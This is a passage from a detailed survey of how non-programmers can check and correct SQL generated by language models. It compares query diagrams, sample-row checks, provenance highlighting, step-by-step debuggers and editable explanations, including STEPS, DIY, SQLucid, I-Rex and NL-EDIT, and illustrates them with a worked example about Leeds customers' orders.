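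They also define a query pattern, which they describe informally as a certain way of writing a query. To compare two equivalent queries, they treat every mention of a table as a separate table with its own name. The queries have the same pattern if these tables can be paired up so that the renamed queries still always return the same result. By also translating table and column names, they can compare queries on different databases. For example, "sailors who have reserved all boats" and "suppliers who supply all parts" have similar patterns, and their diagrams have the same shape. A user who had learned to recognise that shape could recognise it in queries on other databases.

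The definition leads to a result that bears on step-by-step displays too. Relational algebra describes a query as a series of operations on tables, and Gatterbauer and Dunne prove that its basic operations cannot preserve every pattern. The logical form of the sailors query mentions the table of sailors once, while the version in relational algebra needs it three times. Written as steps, that version goes roughly like this:

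1. Pair every sailor with every boat.
2. Cross out the pairs that appear in the reservations.
3. List the sailors who still appear in some pair.
4. Remove them from the list of all sailors.

This is correct, but steps 1 to 3 have little in common with the question. Better-written steps might be more direct, but for questions with "all" or "only", a diagram or paraphrase can stay closer to what the user asked.

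Gatterbauer and Dunne also checked 59 queries from five textbooks. Relational diagrams could preserve the pattern of 56, QueryVis 53 and relational algebra 48. The queries came from chapters on the logical notation itself, so these results provide little evidence about the questions people ask at work.

In their experiment, 50 Mechanical Turk workers identified which of four patterns a query followed, alternating between SQL and diagrams over 32 questions. With sailors and boats as the example, the patterns were sailors who had reserved some boat, no boat, not all boats, and all boats. The workers were faster and more accurate with the diagrams. The study included only workers with a good record on earlier tasks and at least 16 correct answers, which 58 of 120 submissions met. Since correct answers on either display counted towards the 16, someone who could read only the diagrams might have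 passed. But the study was meant to test SQL users, and its tutorial again explained each diagram through SQL. Recognising one of four familiar patterns is also easier than checking an arbitrary query.

### Whether someone without SQL could read them

These diagrams may be too complicated for the people who need them most. Northeastern University's own account describes them as looking, to an untrained eye, like pieces of a spreadsheet connected by arrows. Diagrams of logic are more than a century old, as the title of Gatterbauer's *A Comprehensive Tutorial on over 100 Years of Diagrammatic Representations* (2024) indicates. Researchers have spent about as long working on how to interpret the ones invented by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, according to Gatterbauer and Dunne.

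The appendix to *QueryVis* compares a query for sailors who reserve only red boats with one for sailors who reserve all red boats. Under the QueryVis rules, both diagrams contain the same three tables, the same two connections and the same filter for red. The "only" diagram has a double border around the reservations table, while the "all" diagram has it around the boats table and both arrows point the other way. Leventidis and colleagues present this as a case where the diagrams bring out a difference that is hard to see in SQL, and for a trained reader they probably do. Someone who has not learned what a double border means would see two nearly identical pictures, but would already understand the one word that differs between the English descriptions.

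Leventidis and colleagues anticipate this objection, replying that any notation may look "cryptic to a novice", that the logic of the hard queries is itself difficult, and that after a short tutorial, a few boxes can be easier to read than dense SQL. Their experiment supports this for people who know SQL. They chose boxes for tables because most database users have seen similar diagrams of a database's layout, and their tutorial could explain a double border by pointing to the SQL it replaces. A non-programmer has neither advantage, so we can't tell from the two-minute tutorial how long she would need to learn the notation.

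Her alternative to the diagram would be a sentence, not SQL, and the six-box query about beers has a very short one: "Find drinkers who like a unique set of beers." In 2020 the designers could reasonably object that software produced long sentences and handled only simple queries. In 2022 Gatterbauer and colleagues knew of no tool that could put a query like this one into natural words. Language models can now produce such sentences easily, though not always accurately. The diagram's remaining advantage is that it is generated from the query by fixed rules, which matters most when the query contains an error that a model's sentence would hide. It is still unknown whether a non-programmer would find that error in the diagram, because the experiments compared diagrams with SQL and used sentences only as answer choices.

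Gatterbauer, one of the designers, predicted in 2011 that databases would come to visualise queries, but in 2022 he and his colleagues acknowledged that this had not widely happened. They wondered whether query diagrams, like earlier visual query languages, would prove attractive in theory but less useful in practice. One of their suggestions was to combine the diagrams with example data, so that users could see how individual records do or do not fit the query.

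## Running the query on rows the user can check

Non-programmers can often judge an operation's effect on five rows even if they don't understand the operation. A shop manager may not know what a join is, but if she sees a few orders before a step and the ones left after it, she can tell whether the step kept the right ones, because she knows her customers and what she asked.

Rows also avoid the problem of loose wording, because queries that fit the same vague sentence return different rows on suitable data. Rows can expose a misunderstanding of the data too, such as the annotator's mistake about "K-12".

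People who know SQL check their queries in much the same way. For *Debugging Database Queries*, Gathani, Lim and Battle (2020) reviewed 112 papers and tools and interviewed 20 database users, from students to full-time analysts. The interviewees rarely used the debugging features of commercial tools. They mostly tested queries by hand, one clause or nested query at a time, and complained about having to do so. Gathani and colleagues concluded that showing intermediate results, the tables produced between steps, was one of the few ideas in the research literature that matched what people already did.

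### Five orders from Leeds

Here are five new orders, all placed by Leeds customers in 2025. Ben is a different customer from the Ben in the earlier table. The last column shows the effect of the model's faulty query, which keeps individual orders above £100 and counts them.

| customer | amount (£) | after the WHERE clause |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 120 | kept |
| Ann | 150 | kept |
| Ben | 60 | removed |
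| Ben | 70 | removed |
| Cal | 40 | removed |

The faulty query returns 2. The correct query totals each customer's orders (270 for Ann, 130 for Ben and 40 for Cal), keeps Ann and Ben, and also returns 2. Anyone who compares only the answers will accept the faulty query. But its filtered rows list Ann twice and omit Ben, and the manager, who wanted a list of customers, can object to both errors without knowing any SQL.

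Ann's second appearance is easier to notice than Ben's absence, because the manager has to remember that Ben was in the previous table. Keeping removed rows on the screen, crossed out, would help. *Writing Debug Tables*, a page from Stanford's CS145 database course, teaches students to check model-written SQL this way on paper. They list nine rows, go through the clauses in order and cross out whatever each clause drops.

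If Ann places one more order, for £110, the faulty query returns 3 and the correct one still returns 2. The manager no longer needs the intermediate rows, because she can count the big spenders by hand, get 2, and see that the query's answer is wrong.

The sixth row matters because the two errors in the query push the answer in opposite directions. Let *E* be the number of surplus counts, one for every order above £100 after a customer's first, and let *M* be the number of customers whose orders add up to more than £100 although no single order does. Then

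faulty answer − correct answer = *E* − *M*.

With five rows, *E* and *M* are both 1 and cancel out. With six rows, *E* is 2. If every customer had placed exactly one order, *E* and *M* would both be 0. The two queries would then keep the same rows, and the user could not find the mistake by looking at them.

### DIY and the hand calculation

*DIY* (Narechania, Fourney and colleagues, 2021) describes Debug-It-Yourself, a sandbox built for this kind of check. People who don't know SQL can use it to explore a generated query.

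DIY shows the user a mapping between words in the question and parts of the query. If the model has chosen the wrong name, the user can correct the mapping from a drop-down menu of alternatives. For example, when asked the question about where students currently live, a model picked their permanent addresses. In a display like DIY's, the user would see "currently live" matched to the permanent address column and could choose another.

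The second is a sample database, which Narechania and colleagues call a "small-but-relevant" subset of the real one. The third is an explanation of the query in words and data. *SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024), the paper on a later tool of the same name, reports that DIY words its steps using templates and shows the intermediate results on the sample.

The user then does what Narechania and colleagues call a back-of-the-envelope calculation. She works out the answer from the few rows and compares it with what the query returned. The method is attractive because she needs only the question and some arithmetic. It also gives her an independent answer, whereas someone reading a paraphrase has only the system's own account of what the query does.

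Fixing a query is harder than detecting an error in it. Tian and colleagues point out that menus like DIY's let a user swap table names, column names and values, but not add a join or a grouping. The manager could detect the Leeds error by adding up Ben's orders, but she couldn't add the missing GROUP BY from the menus.

In an exploratory study, Narechania and colleagues watched 12 people use DIY to judge answers and to find and fix errors. The abstract reports benefits and observations about people's debugging strategies but gives no hit rate, false-alarm rate or count of completed tasks. Any such figure would have been rough with only 12 people. Tian and colleagues' summary of the study says that participants liked the explanations and wanted richer ones for difficult operations such as joins and compound clauses. Controlled studies have since compared DIY with other tools.

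### Highlighting the cells a query used

When the data sits in a single table, a display can leave the table whole and mark what the query touched. Berant, Deutch and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts*, did this for questions about tables from Wikipedia. Their method relies on provenance, the record of which data an answer came from, and it divides the cells into nested sets:

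- coloured cells are the answer itself, or the cells from which the query computed it;
- framed cells also include those that the query examined on the way;
- lit cells take in the whole of every column that the query used.

When a query computes the difference between Fiji's and Tonga's medal totals, the interface colours the cells containing 130 and 20, frames the names Fiji and Tonga, and highlights the Nation and Total columns. It also shows each query with a sentence generated from it by fixed rules.

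The highlights are most useful when a wrong query gives the right answer. One question asks for the last year in which a football team belonged to the USL A-League. The correct query finds the latest year in the rows for that league, which is 2004. A wrong candidate finds the earliest year among the rows with the highest value in the Open Cup column, which is also 2004. The highlights show that one query uses the League column and the other uses the Open Cup column, so the user hardly needs to read the sentences to tell them apart.

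Berant and colleagues tested sentences and highlights as explanations of database queries with 35 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers had to be adults living in an English-speaking country but did not need to know anything about databases. Each worker answered 20 questions. For each question, they saw seven candidate queries with these explanations and either picked the one they thought was right or said that none was. They succeeded 78.4% of the time. Non-experts who saw only the queries in their formal language could not pick out the correct ones.

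In 392 of the 700 cases the list included a correct query, and workers chose it in 312 of them (80%). The overall success rate implies that in the other 308 cases they correctly answered "none" about 77% of the time and accepted a wrong query in the rest. Workers also rejected some correct queries. Berant and colleagues tried a rule that used the system's first choice whenever a worker answered "none". It got 29 more cases right than the workers had, which means that workers had turned down a correct first choice 29 times.

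Even so, the workers were right in 44.6% of cases, compared with 37.1% for the system's first choice. The combined rule was right in 48.7%. Workers would have far less room to improve on a model that is right 80% of the time.

In a second experiment, ten workers saw sentences and highlights for 20 questions, and another ten saw only the sentences. The first group took 16.2 minutes on average and the second took 24.7, though the medians were closer, at 16.6 and 20.7. Both groups had the same sentences, so the highlights account for the faster times. The two groups were equally accurate. Ten people per group is too few to rule out a small gain in accuracy, but there is no sign of a large one.

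Provenance can also be put into words. *NLProv*, the system in *Explaining Natural Language Query Results* (2020), describes how the data led to each answer. When an answer has many derivations, the system can group or summarise them to shorten the explanation. The 22 non-experts who tried it rated the explanations from 3 to 5, with the summaries scoring highest, but nobody tested whether they could spot a wrong query.

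### Which rows make a sample informative

Highlighting works on a table that fits the screen. For larger tables, Berant and colleagues pick one row that contributed to the answer, one that the query examined but did not use for the answer, and one that it did not examine. For a subtraction, they pick two rows of the first kind, one for each number. They argue that three rows are enough because the highlights only have to explain the query, not its answer.

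Applied to the faulty Leeds query, with the joined rows treated as one table, the rule might select these:

| customer | city | amount (£) | date | role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Leeds | 120 | 2025 | counted |
| Ben | Leeds | 60 | 2025 | right city and year, amount too small |
| Dev | York | 30 | 2024 | meets no condition |

The result looks correct, since the query counts Ann, who spent more than £100, and leaves out Ben, who spent £60 in these rows. The sample shows clearly what the query does, but it is a poor test of whether the query is right. The mistake is in how the query handles several orders by the same person, and no one in the sample has more than one.

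The five-row sample does better because each customer exposes a different error. Ann has two large orders, which exposes the double counting. Ben has two small ones that add up to more than £100, which exposes the condition on single orders. Cal exposes a query that ignores spending and counts all Leeds customers. Without him, that query would return 2, the correct answer, and pass the test.

Drawing rows at random would seldom produce such a sample. If a tool keeps one order in a hundred, the chance of keeping both of Ben's orders is one in ten thousand. Sampling customers and keeping all their orders preserves their totals, but the sample may still include no one like Ben.

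The tool has only the faulty query to work from, but the rows that matter depend on the query the user wanted. It can still make reasonable guesses from the query's structure. For a join, it can include a customer with several orders and one with none. A row with no match would also have exposed the reference query that left out the Boeing with no flights. For a filter, it can include values just above and just below the limit. In an example from Berant and colleagues, "more than 4 games" and "at least 5 games and less than 17" produced identical highlights on a table of footballers. They advise users to go to the sentences in such cases, but a player with 20 games would have shown the difference. SQLDriller avoids some of the guesswork because it has several candidate queries to compare.

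### When the sample disagrees with the database

Suppose the manager's query returns 412 on her real database and 2 on the sample. This may not bother her, since five orders obviously cannot contain 412 customers, but other differences are harder to explain. Tian and colleagues report that users were confused in both DIY's own study and a later one when the sample lacked some of the relevant data and so gave different results from the full database.

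A sample that omits some rows can make a correct query look wrong. If the sample contains only Ben's £60 order, the correct query leaves him out, and the manager, who remembers that he spent £130, rejects it. Comparisons with an average are worse, because the average itself changes with the sample. Ann, Ben and Cal spent about £147 on average, so a query for customers who spent more than average returns Ann, who spent £270. If the average in the full database is £300, the same query leaves her out when run on all the rows. Both results are correct, but the manager has to understand why to trust either.

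Keeping all the orders of each sampled customer removes the first kind of confusion. The only way to remove the second is to tell users that the sample is a separate, smaller shop with its own average, and some users will forget this.

### SQLucid's results for each step

Tian and colleagues' SQLucid instead runs every step on the entire database. It uses fixed rules to turn a query into numbered steps in plain language, which the user can edit. When she clicks a step's number, she sees the table that step produces.

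To produce that table, SQLucid builds a temporary query out of the chosen step and all the steps before it. Some of these fragments are not valid SQL, most often because they have no SELECT clause yet, so the program fills the gap with a placeholder, `SELECT *`, which returns every column. For the cheapest flight from Los Angeles to Honolulu, the temporary queries are:

| Step | Temporary query | What the user sees |
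|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the flights | `SELECT * FROM flight` | every flight |
| 2. Keep Los Angeles to Honolulu | `SELECT * FROM flight WHERE origin = 'Los Angeles' AND destination = 'Honolulu'` | the flights on that route |
| 3. Return the lowest price | `SELECT MIN(price) FROM flight WHERE origin = 'Los Angeles' AND destination = 'Honolulu'` | one price |

On the five Leeds orders, step 2 of the faulty query would produce Ann's two rows. The correct query is harder to show because it groups rows. After GROUP BY, `SELECT *` is an error in many databases, and some others return one arbitrary row for each group. To be useful, the display of that step has to show the totals of 270, 130 and 40, so the placeholder has to include the sum that the next step will test.

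The intermediate table helps most with joins. In a pilot with three people, Tian and colleagues found that participants struggled with joins and with the key columns that connect tables. In their example, a social scientist does not understand what "merge data in table flight and table travel" means. She clicks on the step, sees a table with the columns of both tables, and compares a few of its rows with the original tables.

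The pilot participants also lost time looking for the columns mentioned in the explanation. SQLucid therefore prints each table or column name in the explanation in blue, like a link. Hovering over a table name switches the database panel to that table, and hovering over a column name scrolls to the column and turns it yellow. The links are reliable at first because the program that writes the steps records which column each phrase came from. After the user edits a step, SQLucid matches the new wording to column names by spelling, counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. Tian and colleagues had tried matching by meaning, but it often failed on abbreviated or similar names.

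If the manager hovered over "amount", she would see the orders table, where each row holds the amount of one order, and that is a fair hint about what is wrong with the query. Ann's duplicate would be harder to find, because the filtered table now has 412 rows and the first page may well show a different customer in every row, with nothing that looks odd. Tian and colleagues decided against asking users to mark the wrong rows in a result for a similar reason, since going through many records is slow and tedious. SQLucid's user studies compared it with DIY and measured what the intermediate results contribute.

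### Tracing one answer back through I-Rex

The full database is manageable again if the user can start from one suspicious answer and see only the rows behind it. I-Rex, a debugger for people who write SQL, works this way. *I-Rex* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a query that estimates each bar's weekly revenue. On each visit to a bar, a drinker buys one bottle of every beer there that they like, plus one of any beer that costs $2 or less. The query returns $38.50 for a bar called Edge, which seems too high.

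The user pins that row, and I-Rex marks the data that produced it:

| drinker | beer | price ($) | visits | revenue ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Amstel | 4.00 | 4 | 16.00 |
| Dan | Amstel | 4.00 | 3 | 12.00 |
| Ben | Corona | 1.50 | 4 | 6.00 |
| Dan | Corona | 1.50 | 3 | 4.50 |

She then steps through the combinations of input rows. For Ben and Amstel, I-Rex draws the WHERE condition as a small tree with the values filled in. The test for a cheap beer is false and the test for a beer that Ben likes is true. She opens the nested query behind the second test, which I-Rex treats like a function called with Ben's name, and finds that it returns Budweiser and Dixie. The query only checks whether Ben likes any beer at all. Adding the missing condition removes his $16, and Edge earns $22.50.

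An ordinary listing of steps can't show this nested query by itself, because it refers to a drinker from the outer query and has no result until someone supplies a name. The database engine's plan doesn't help either, because the engine usually rewrites such queries into joins that look nothing like the original. I-Rex always follows the query as written and processes rows in a fixed order, so a small change to the query leaves the rest of the display unchanged.

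I-Rex needs no sample because it computes only the one page of rows the user is viewing. This saves a lot of work, but a page can still be slow to compute. For the most demanding query in Hu and colleagues' tests, on a 10-gigabyte database, a page took 32 to 37 seconds, while the database's ordinary method took two minutes or more. Hu and colleagues suggest small example databases as a complement.

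In a 2022 test of I-Rex in an undergraduate course, students who had just learned SQL received two problems in random order. Each problem included a wrong query, its output and the correct output, and students had to describe the bugs. They could use I-Rex only on the second problem, and nearly half chose not to. Of 237 participants, 140 gave usable answers to both problems.

| Problem | Display | Answers | Mean time | Mean bugs found |
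|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | with I-Rex | 38 | 12.9 min | 1.13 of 2 |
| 1 | without | 102 | 20.6 min | 1.18 of 2 |
| 2 | with I-Rex | 37 | 19.1 min | 1.91 of 3 |
| 2 | without | 103 | 27.6 min | 1.85 of 3 |

Students with I-Rex finished about eight minutes sooner on both problems (*p* < 0.001) and did not find more bugs. Hu and colleagues conclude that the tool makes debugging more efficient, but the study's design allows other explanations. Everyone who used I-Rex was on their second problem, so they had some practice and less time left in the session, while about two thirds of the answers written without it came from students on their first. The students who chose the tool may also have been more confident. Some students found its many panels intimidating, and others preferred to write their own test queries.

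The students also knew from the start that the query was wrong, because they had the correct output. A manager checking the Leeds query does not have it. Even with the correct output and every intermediate row available, the students who used I-Rex found only 57% of the bugs in one problem and 64% in the other.

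## Written steps that the user can edit

Sample rows can show a manager that a query is wrong, but she can't use them to fix it. With written steps, she can read what the query does and correct the faulty step, and the software then regenerates only that part of the query.

Editing a step is attractive because it leaves the model less to work out than other kinds of feedback do. If the user rewords her question or complains in a chat, the model has to guess which part of the query she means, and it may introduce errors in parts that were right. An edited step shows where the change belongs, and comparing the old wording with the new shows what the change is. She could instead mark wrong rows in a result, but, as Tian and colleagues point out in the SQLucid paper, a model that rewrites a query to fit marked rows may fit only those rows.

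*Fragment-Driven Natural Language Interaction with Databases* (Baik, 2020) proposed a version of this idea but did not evaluate it. The user would add or remove short phrases, each tied to a piece of the SQL. Tian, Zhang and colleagues built and tested a fuller system, STEPS, described in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (2023). SQLucid is based on STEPS.

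### How STEPS writes the steps

STEPS takes a query from any text-to-SQL model and parses it into a syntax tree. The root of the tree is the whole query, the branches are its parts, and the leaves are single words and symbols. STEPS cuts the tree into six kinds of clause: FROM with its joins, WHERE, GROUP BY, HAVING, ORDER BY and SELECT. It then goes through the leaves of each clause in order and replaces each one with a fixed phrase:

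| SQL | Phrase |
|---|---|
| FROM | In table |
| JOIN | and table |
| SELECT | Return |
| COUNT(*) | the number of records |
| SUM(column) | the sum value of the column |
| GROUP BY | Group the records based on |
| WHERE | Keep the records where |
| HAVING | Keep the groups where |
| > | is greater than |

STEPS joins the phrases for each clause into one sentence, then sorts the sentences into execution order, so "Return" usually comes last. Like the QueryVis diagrams, the steps come from fixed rules alone.

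The faulty Leeds query has three clauses, so it becomes three steps:

1. In table customers and table orders.
2. Keep the records where the city of customers is Leeds and the date of orders is greater than or equal to 2025-01-01 and the date of orders is less than 2026-01-01 and the amount of orders is greater than 100.
3. Return the number of records.

These steps are accurate but rather hard to use. The manager asked about customers, but step 3 counts "records", the rules' word for any rows. She has to work out from step 1 that a record here is a customer paired with an order, which was clear from the precise paraphrase "Count the orders over £100". Worse, "the amount of orders is greater than 100" sounds like a condition on how many orders there are. STEPS lets someone write a list of readable names for each database, and calling the column "order value" would fix this. The published rules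 have no phrase for ON or LEFT JOIN, so step 1 would not reveal a join on the wrong columns or the kind of join that dropped the Boeing with no flights.

For nested queries, STEPS translates each inner query by the same method and puts a heading in front of it. The published grammar allows a nested query inside a condition but not in FROM, where the correct Leeds query has one. An equivalent query counts the customers whose names appear in a list that the inner query produces. In STEPS's wording, that would come out roughly as follows:

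- *Start the first query:*
  1. In table customers and table orders.
  2. Keep the records where the city of customers is Leeds and the date of orders is in 2025 (shortened here).
  3. Group the records based on the name of customers.
  4. Keep the groups where the sum value of the amount of orders is greater than 100.
  5. Return the name of customers.
- *Start the second query:*
  6. In table customers.
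  7. Keep the records where the name is in the first query.
  8. Return the number of records.

This works because the inner query makes sense on its own. In the query about bars that serve only drinks a person likes, the inner query doesn't make sense on its own, and the published grammar has no NOT EXISTS.

### How an edit becomes SQL

When the user changes a step, STEPS first checks whether the change is simple enough to make without a model. It splits the old and new sentences into phrases, so that a two-word column name stays together, and lines them up with the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm. The algorithm finds the best pairing of the phrases while keeping both sentences in order, and leaves a gap where one sentence has a phrase that the other lacks.

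| Old step | New step | What lines up | Change to the SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the permanent address of students | Return the current address of students | one column with another | swap the column |
| Return the name of customers | Return the name and the city of customers | a gap with "city" | add the column to SELECT |
| Return the name and the city of customers | Return the name of customers | "city" with a gap | remove the column |

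The swap also works for table names and for values such as Leeds or 100. Adding a column works only in SELECT.

More complicated edits go to a text-to-clause model, which turns one sentence into one clause. To train it, Tian and colleagues used their explanation rules to generate a sentence for each clause of the queries in the Spider benchmark. They then varied the wording with a synonym list and QuillBot, a commercial paraphrasing tool, producing about 83,000 sentence-clause pairs. The model reproduced 90.6% of clauses exactly in cross-validation.

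The direct changes are about 22,000 times faster than the model, but users would hardly notice, because the model takes only a tenth of a second. The direct changes also do not make STEPS more accurate. When the simulation described below started from SmBoP, a stronger text-to-SQL model, accuracy was 98.1% with or without them. Direct changes alone raised accuracy only from 74.5% to 78.8%, which suggests that most wrong queries need more than a change of names.

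The synonym list contains mistakes. It gives "no less than" as a synonym for "greater than", so a manager who writes "no less than £100" may get a filter that leaves out customers who spent exactly £100. It also gives "amount of" as a synonym for "number of".

STEPS then puts the clauses back together, using three rules to prevent errors:

- If a step mentions a table that FROM lacks, STEPS joins that table through the key column that links the two.
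- If there are several SELECT, WHERE or HAVING clauses at the same level of nesting, STEPS merges them into one.
- If there are several GROUP BY or ORDER BY clauses, STEPS keeps only the first.

The last two rules can make a reasonable edit fail. In the example that Tian and colleagues give, merging joins the conditions with AND. If the manager wants to include York and adds the step "Keep the records where the city of customers is York", the query will require customers to live in both cities and return none. If a query wrongly groups by city, and she adds a correct grouping below that step without deleting it, STEPS will discard the one she added.

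### Repairing the Leeds query

The shortest repair takes four edits:

1. In step 2, delete the condition on the amount.
2. After step 2, add "Group the records based on the name of customers."
3. Below that, add "Keep the groups where the sum value of the amount of orders is greater than 100."
4. Change the last step to "Return the name of customers."

STEPS would then assemble this query:

```sql
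SELECT customers.name
FROM customers
JOIN orders ON orders.customer = customers.name
WHERE customers.city = 'Leeds'
  AND orders.date >= '2025-01-01'
  AND orders.date < '2026-01-01'
GROUP BY customers.name
HAVING SUM(orders.amount) > 100;
```

On the eight rows of the first example, the query returns Amira and Ben, and the manager can count the two names. If she forgets the fourth edit, the query counts the records within each group and returns 2 and 3, the numbers of orders that Amira and Ben placed. To get the single answer 2, she would need the nested version with eight steps, which is fairly easy to read, but writing it from scratch is close to programming.

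The wording of the third edit matters too. When STEPS was tested, the model turned the sentence "Ensure that all categories where the total cost of therapy exceeds 1000 are included" into a WHERE clause. It should have written a HAVING clause, because the condition applies to groups. If the manager writes "Keep the customers whose total is over £100", the model could make the same mistake and bring back the error she was trying to remove. Copying the phrase "Keep the groups where" is safer, but she will have seen it only if an earlier query contained a HAVING clause.

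Before any of this, she has to notice that a step is missing. If the model had grouped the orders by city, she would see the line "Group the records based on the city of customers" and could object that she wanted a total for each customer. But the faulty query has no grouping line, and every line it does have seems to match her question. Her question does not mention grouping either, because the word "spent" only implies the need for a total. To notice the gap, she has to know roughly what the steps should be, which is much of the programming knowledge she lacks.

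### A simulation with a perfect user

Tian and colleagues tested STEPS on Spider with a script in place of a person. They used an older model, EditSQL, to write the queries and compared STEPS with three earlier systems: DIY, which offers menus; MISP, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether a column belongs in the query; and NL-EDIT, which accepts free-text corrections.

| System | Accuracy on Spider |
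|---|---|
| EditSQL alone | 57.6% |
| with MISP | 64.4% |
| with DIY | 64.7% |
| with NL-EDIT | 66.6% |
| with STEPS | 97.9% |

STEPS repaired about 95% of the wrong queries. Starting from SmBoP's queries, it reached 96.9% to 98.7% accuracy on Spider and three other benchmarks, including one that replaces words in the questions with synonyms.

The script is given the correct query. It uses STEPS's rules to break that query and the generated one into clauses, then compares them. It deletes the step for any clause that should not be there. For a missing or wrong clause, it writes the correct step by the same rules, has QuillBot reword it, and puts it in the right place. The experiment shows that STEPS can translate reworded versions of its own sentences back into SQL. The experiment assumes a user who finds every error, including missing steps, and states each correction perfectly. Tian and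 colleagues call the result an upper bound. They also tested STEPS with 24 people, who were less accurate than the script.

The comparison with NL-EDIT is also uneven. Tian and colleagues could not get NL-EDIT's code to run, so they used the 66.6% reported in its paper, where real people wrote the corrections and had only one attempt per query. The perfect user of STEPS could edit as many steps as necessary.

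A rough calculation shows how much the benefit of STEPS depends on the user's judgment. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and STEPS repairs 95% of the wrong queries that the user catches. If she catches 60% of them, accuracy rises to about 91%. But if she also mistakenly changes one in seven right queries into wrong ones, accuracy falls back to about 80%.

Tian and colleagues report that, in a test of the later system, SQLucid, on 100 tasks, accuracy rose from 49% without interaction to 89% when someone familiar with the tool used it.

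### Corrections in free text

In NL-EDIT and related work, the user reads the steps but does not edit them. She describes what is wrong in writing, such as "Address is wrong. I want the name of the locations", and a model changes the query. This is less work for her because she doesn't have to write a step in the system's style.

Elgohary, Hosseini and Awadallah (2020), in *Speak to your Parser*, collected such sentences in a dataset called SPLASH. They wrote 57 explanation templates, which cover 85% of Spider's queries, and used them to turn each query into steps. Ten crowd workers with no knowledge of SQL saw a question, the steps and the first two rows of each table. The workers decided whether the steps answered the question and, if not, wrote a correction of no more than about 15 words. Each judgement took about six minutes on average.

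The workers rejected more than 99% of the wrong queries and accepted 96.4% of the 427 correct queries in the set. They also accepted 279 of the 4,982 queries that differed from the reference, but manual checks found that 95.5% of those 279 were equivalent to it and so correct. The workers therefore accepted about 13 of the roughly 4,700 wrong queries.

Ordinary users probably would not do as well. The instructions told the workers that something was wrong with the steps, and over 90% of the queries differed from the reference. Elgohary and colleagues also dropped workers who wrote poor corrections and had others redo their work. Most importantly, the queries came from a 2019 model that got only about 41% of Spider's questions right and made many obvious errors. When asked for the names of races held between 2009 and 2011, it returned the countries of racing circuits whose latitude was between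 2009 and 2011. Readers would easily see that this step is wrong, but the Leeds query contains no such obvious sign of error. Still, SPLASH is good evidence that people who know no SQL can read steps and catch crude errors in them.

Describing the fix was harder. In a sample of 200 corrections, 81.5% fully described what to change, 13.5% described part of it, and 5% only reworded the question. About 55% of the corrections were about something wrong in the query, and 23% were about something missing. Of the edits needed to correct the queries, 58% were replacements and 31% were insertions. These figures fit the idea that people overlook missing parts more often, but the two sets count different things, so the evidence is weak.

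The best model that Elgohary and colleagues tried in 2020 repaired 25% of the wrong queries in the test set. *NL-EDIT* (Elgohary, Meek and colleagues, 2021) raised this to 41%. Its model reads the correction together with the question, the steps and the layout of the database. It then lists clause-level changes, such as "remove maximum grade from SELECT" and "add average grade to SELECT", and a program applies them. Without the displayed steps as input, the model repaired only 27%, because people borrow words from the steps or refer to a step by its number. Without the correction, it still repaired 20%, because it had learned the mistakes that the 2019 model usually made.

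Free-text corrections sometimes led NL-EDIT to change too much. One user asked it to remove the condition that an airport's country is the USA, and it also removed the condition on the airport's name. In 17% of cases, the correction left the query with more errors than before. Editing a single step would have limited the damage to that step.

The benefit also shrank as the underlying models improved:

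| Model that wrote the query | Accuracy alone | With NL-EDIT | Wrong queries repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Struct | 41.3% | 61.6% | 41.1% |
| EditSQL | 57.6% | 66.6% | 28.0% |
| TaBERT | 65.2% | 71.1% | 22.7% |
| RAT-SQL | 69.7% | 74.0% | 21.3% |

Better models make most of their errors on complex queries, which have longer explanations. Elgohary and colleagues suspect that the main difficulty is locating the error in these explanations. STEPS removes that difficulty for the software by having the user point to the error. Another possible reason is that NL-EDIT had learned only from Seq2Struct's mistakes. Present-day language models probably interpret free-text corrections much better than NL-EDIT did. The SQL editor in the 2025 study *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* included a chat box for such models, but the researchers did not record the chat turns, so they had to use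 screen recordings to infer how participants repaired queries.

*Towards Transparent Interactive Semantic Parsing via Step-by-Step Correction* (Mo, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) combines the two approaches for questions about Freebase, a large store of facts. The system shows a query as a series of simpler questions with their answers, and the user can replace, insert or delete any of them. Someone who asked for a country's official language might see the sub-question "What is the capital of the above-named nation?" and replace "capital" with "official language". Corrections raised accuracy from 52.3% to 73.5%. Crowd workers phrased the corrections, but the researchers had already used the reference queries to identify which sub-questions needed correcting. The experiment therefore assumed that the user finds every error, as the STEPS simulation does. The researchers had planned a user study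 but not yet run it.

### Editable plans in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems often let the user intervene before any query exists. *KathDB* (2025) describes a database system in which a language model first writes a "query sketch", a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can inspect and edit the sketch before the system turns each step into an operation. The sketch leaves out technical detail, so it should be easier to read than STEPS's sentences. But it only describes the plan, and the system can still make mistakes when converting the steps into operations. If a step is "add up what each Leeds customer spent in 2025" and the system filters individual orders instead, the sketch will still look correct. STEPS's sentences would show the mistake because they come from the finished query.

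Tursio, the system in *Making Databases Searchable with Deep Context* (2026), shows users how it interpreted each part of their question. With *GenEdit* (2025), which companies use in production, an expert comments on a query in free text. The system then recommends edits to the knowledge that the model draws on, and the expert reviews them and regenerates the query. Submitted edits are tested to check that they have not broken anything else. GenEdit's developers count how many recommended edits are accepted. GenEdit's process may eventually give a non-programmer better queries, but it does not help her check the current one.

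Software now also uses stages to check its own work. In *MCI-SQL* (2026), the model builds a query from smaller ones, runs each and revises it until the result meets the model's own expectations. *VeriPIE* (2026) puts query plans through the proof assistant Lean, which can find a type error before any SQL exists. A type check doesn't show whether the plan answers the question, so VeriPIE also compares candidate queries with one another. The Leeds query has no type error, so a type check would pass it.

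*SPOC-SQL* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is the recent system most similar to STEPS. It splits each question into four stages (tables and columns, filters, grouping, and sorting with limits) and uses a language model, DeepSeek-V3, fine-tuned to handle each one. The user can confirm or correct the result of a stage, and the model then writes the final query from the question and the corrected stages. The table gives the share of queries that returned the right result. Spider-Realistic is a version of Spider whose questions do not name the columns.

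| Stages corrected | Spider | Spider-Realistic |
|---|---|---|
| none | 85.5% | 79.5% |
| tables and columns | 89.7% | 82.3% |
| also filters | 92.7% | 91.3% |
| also grouping | 95.4% | 91.5% |
| also sorting and limits | 95.6% | 93.1% |

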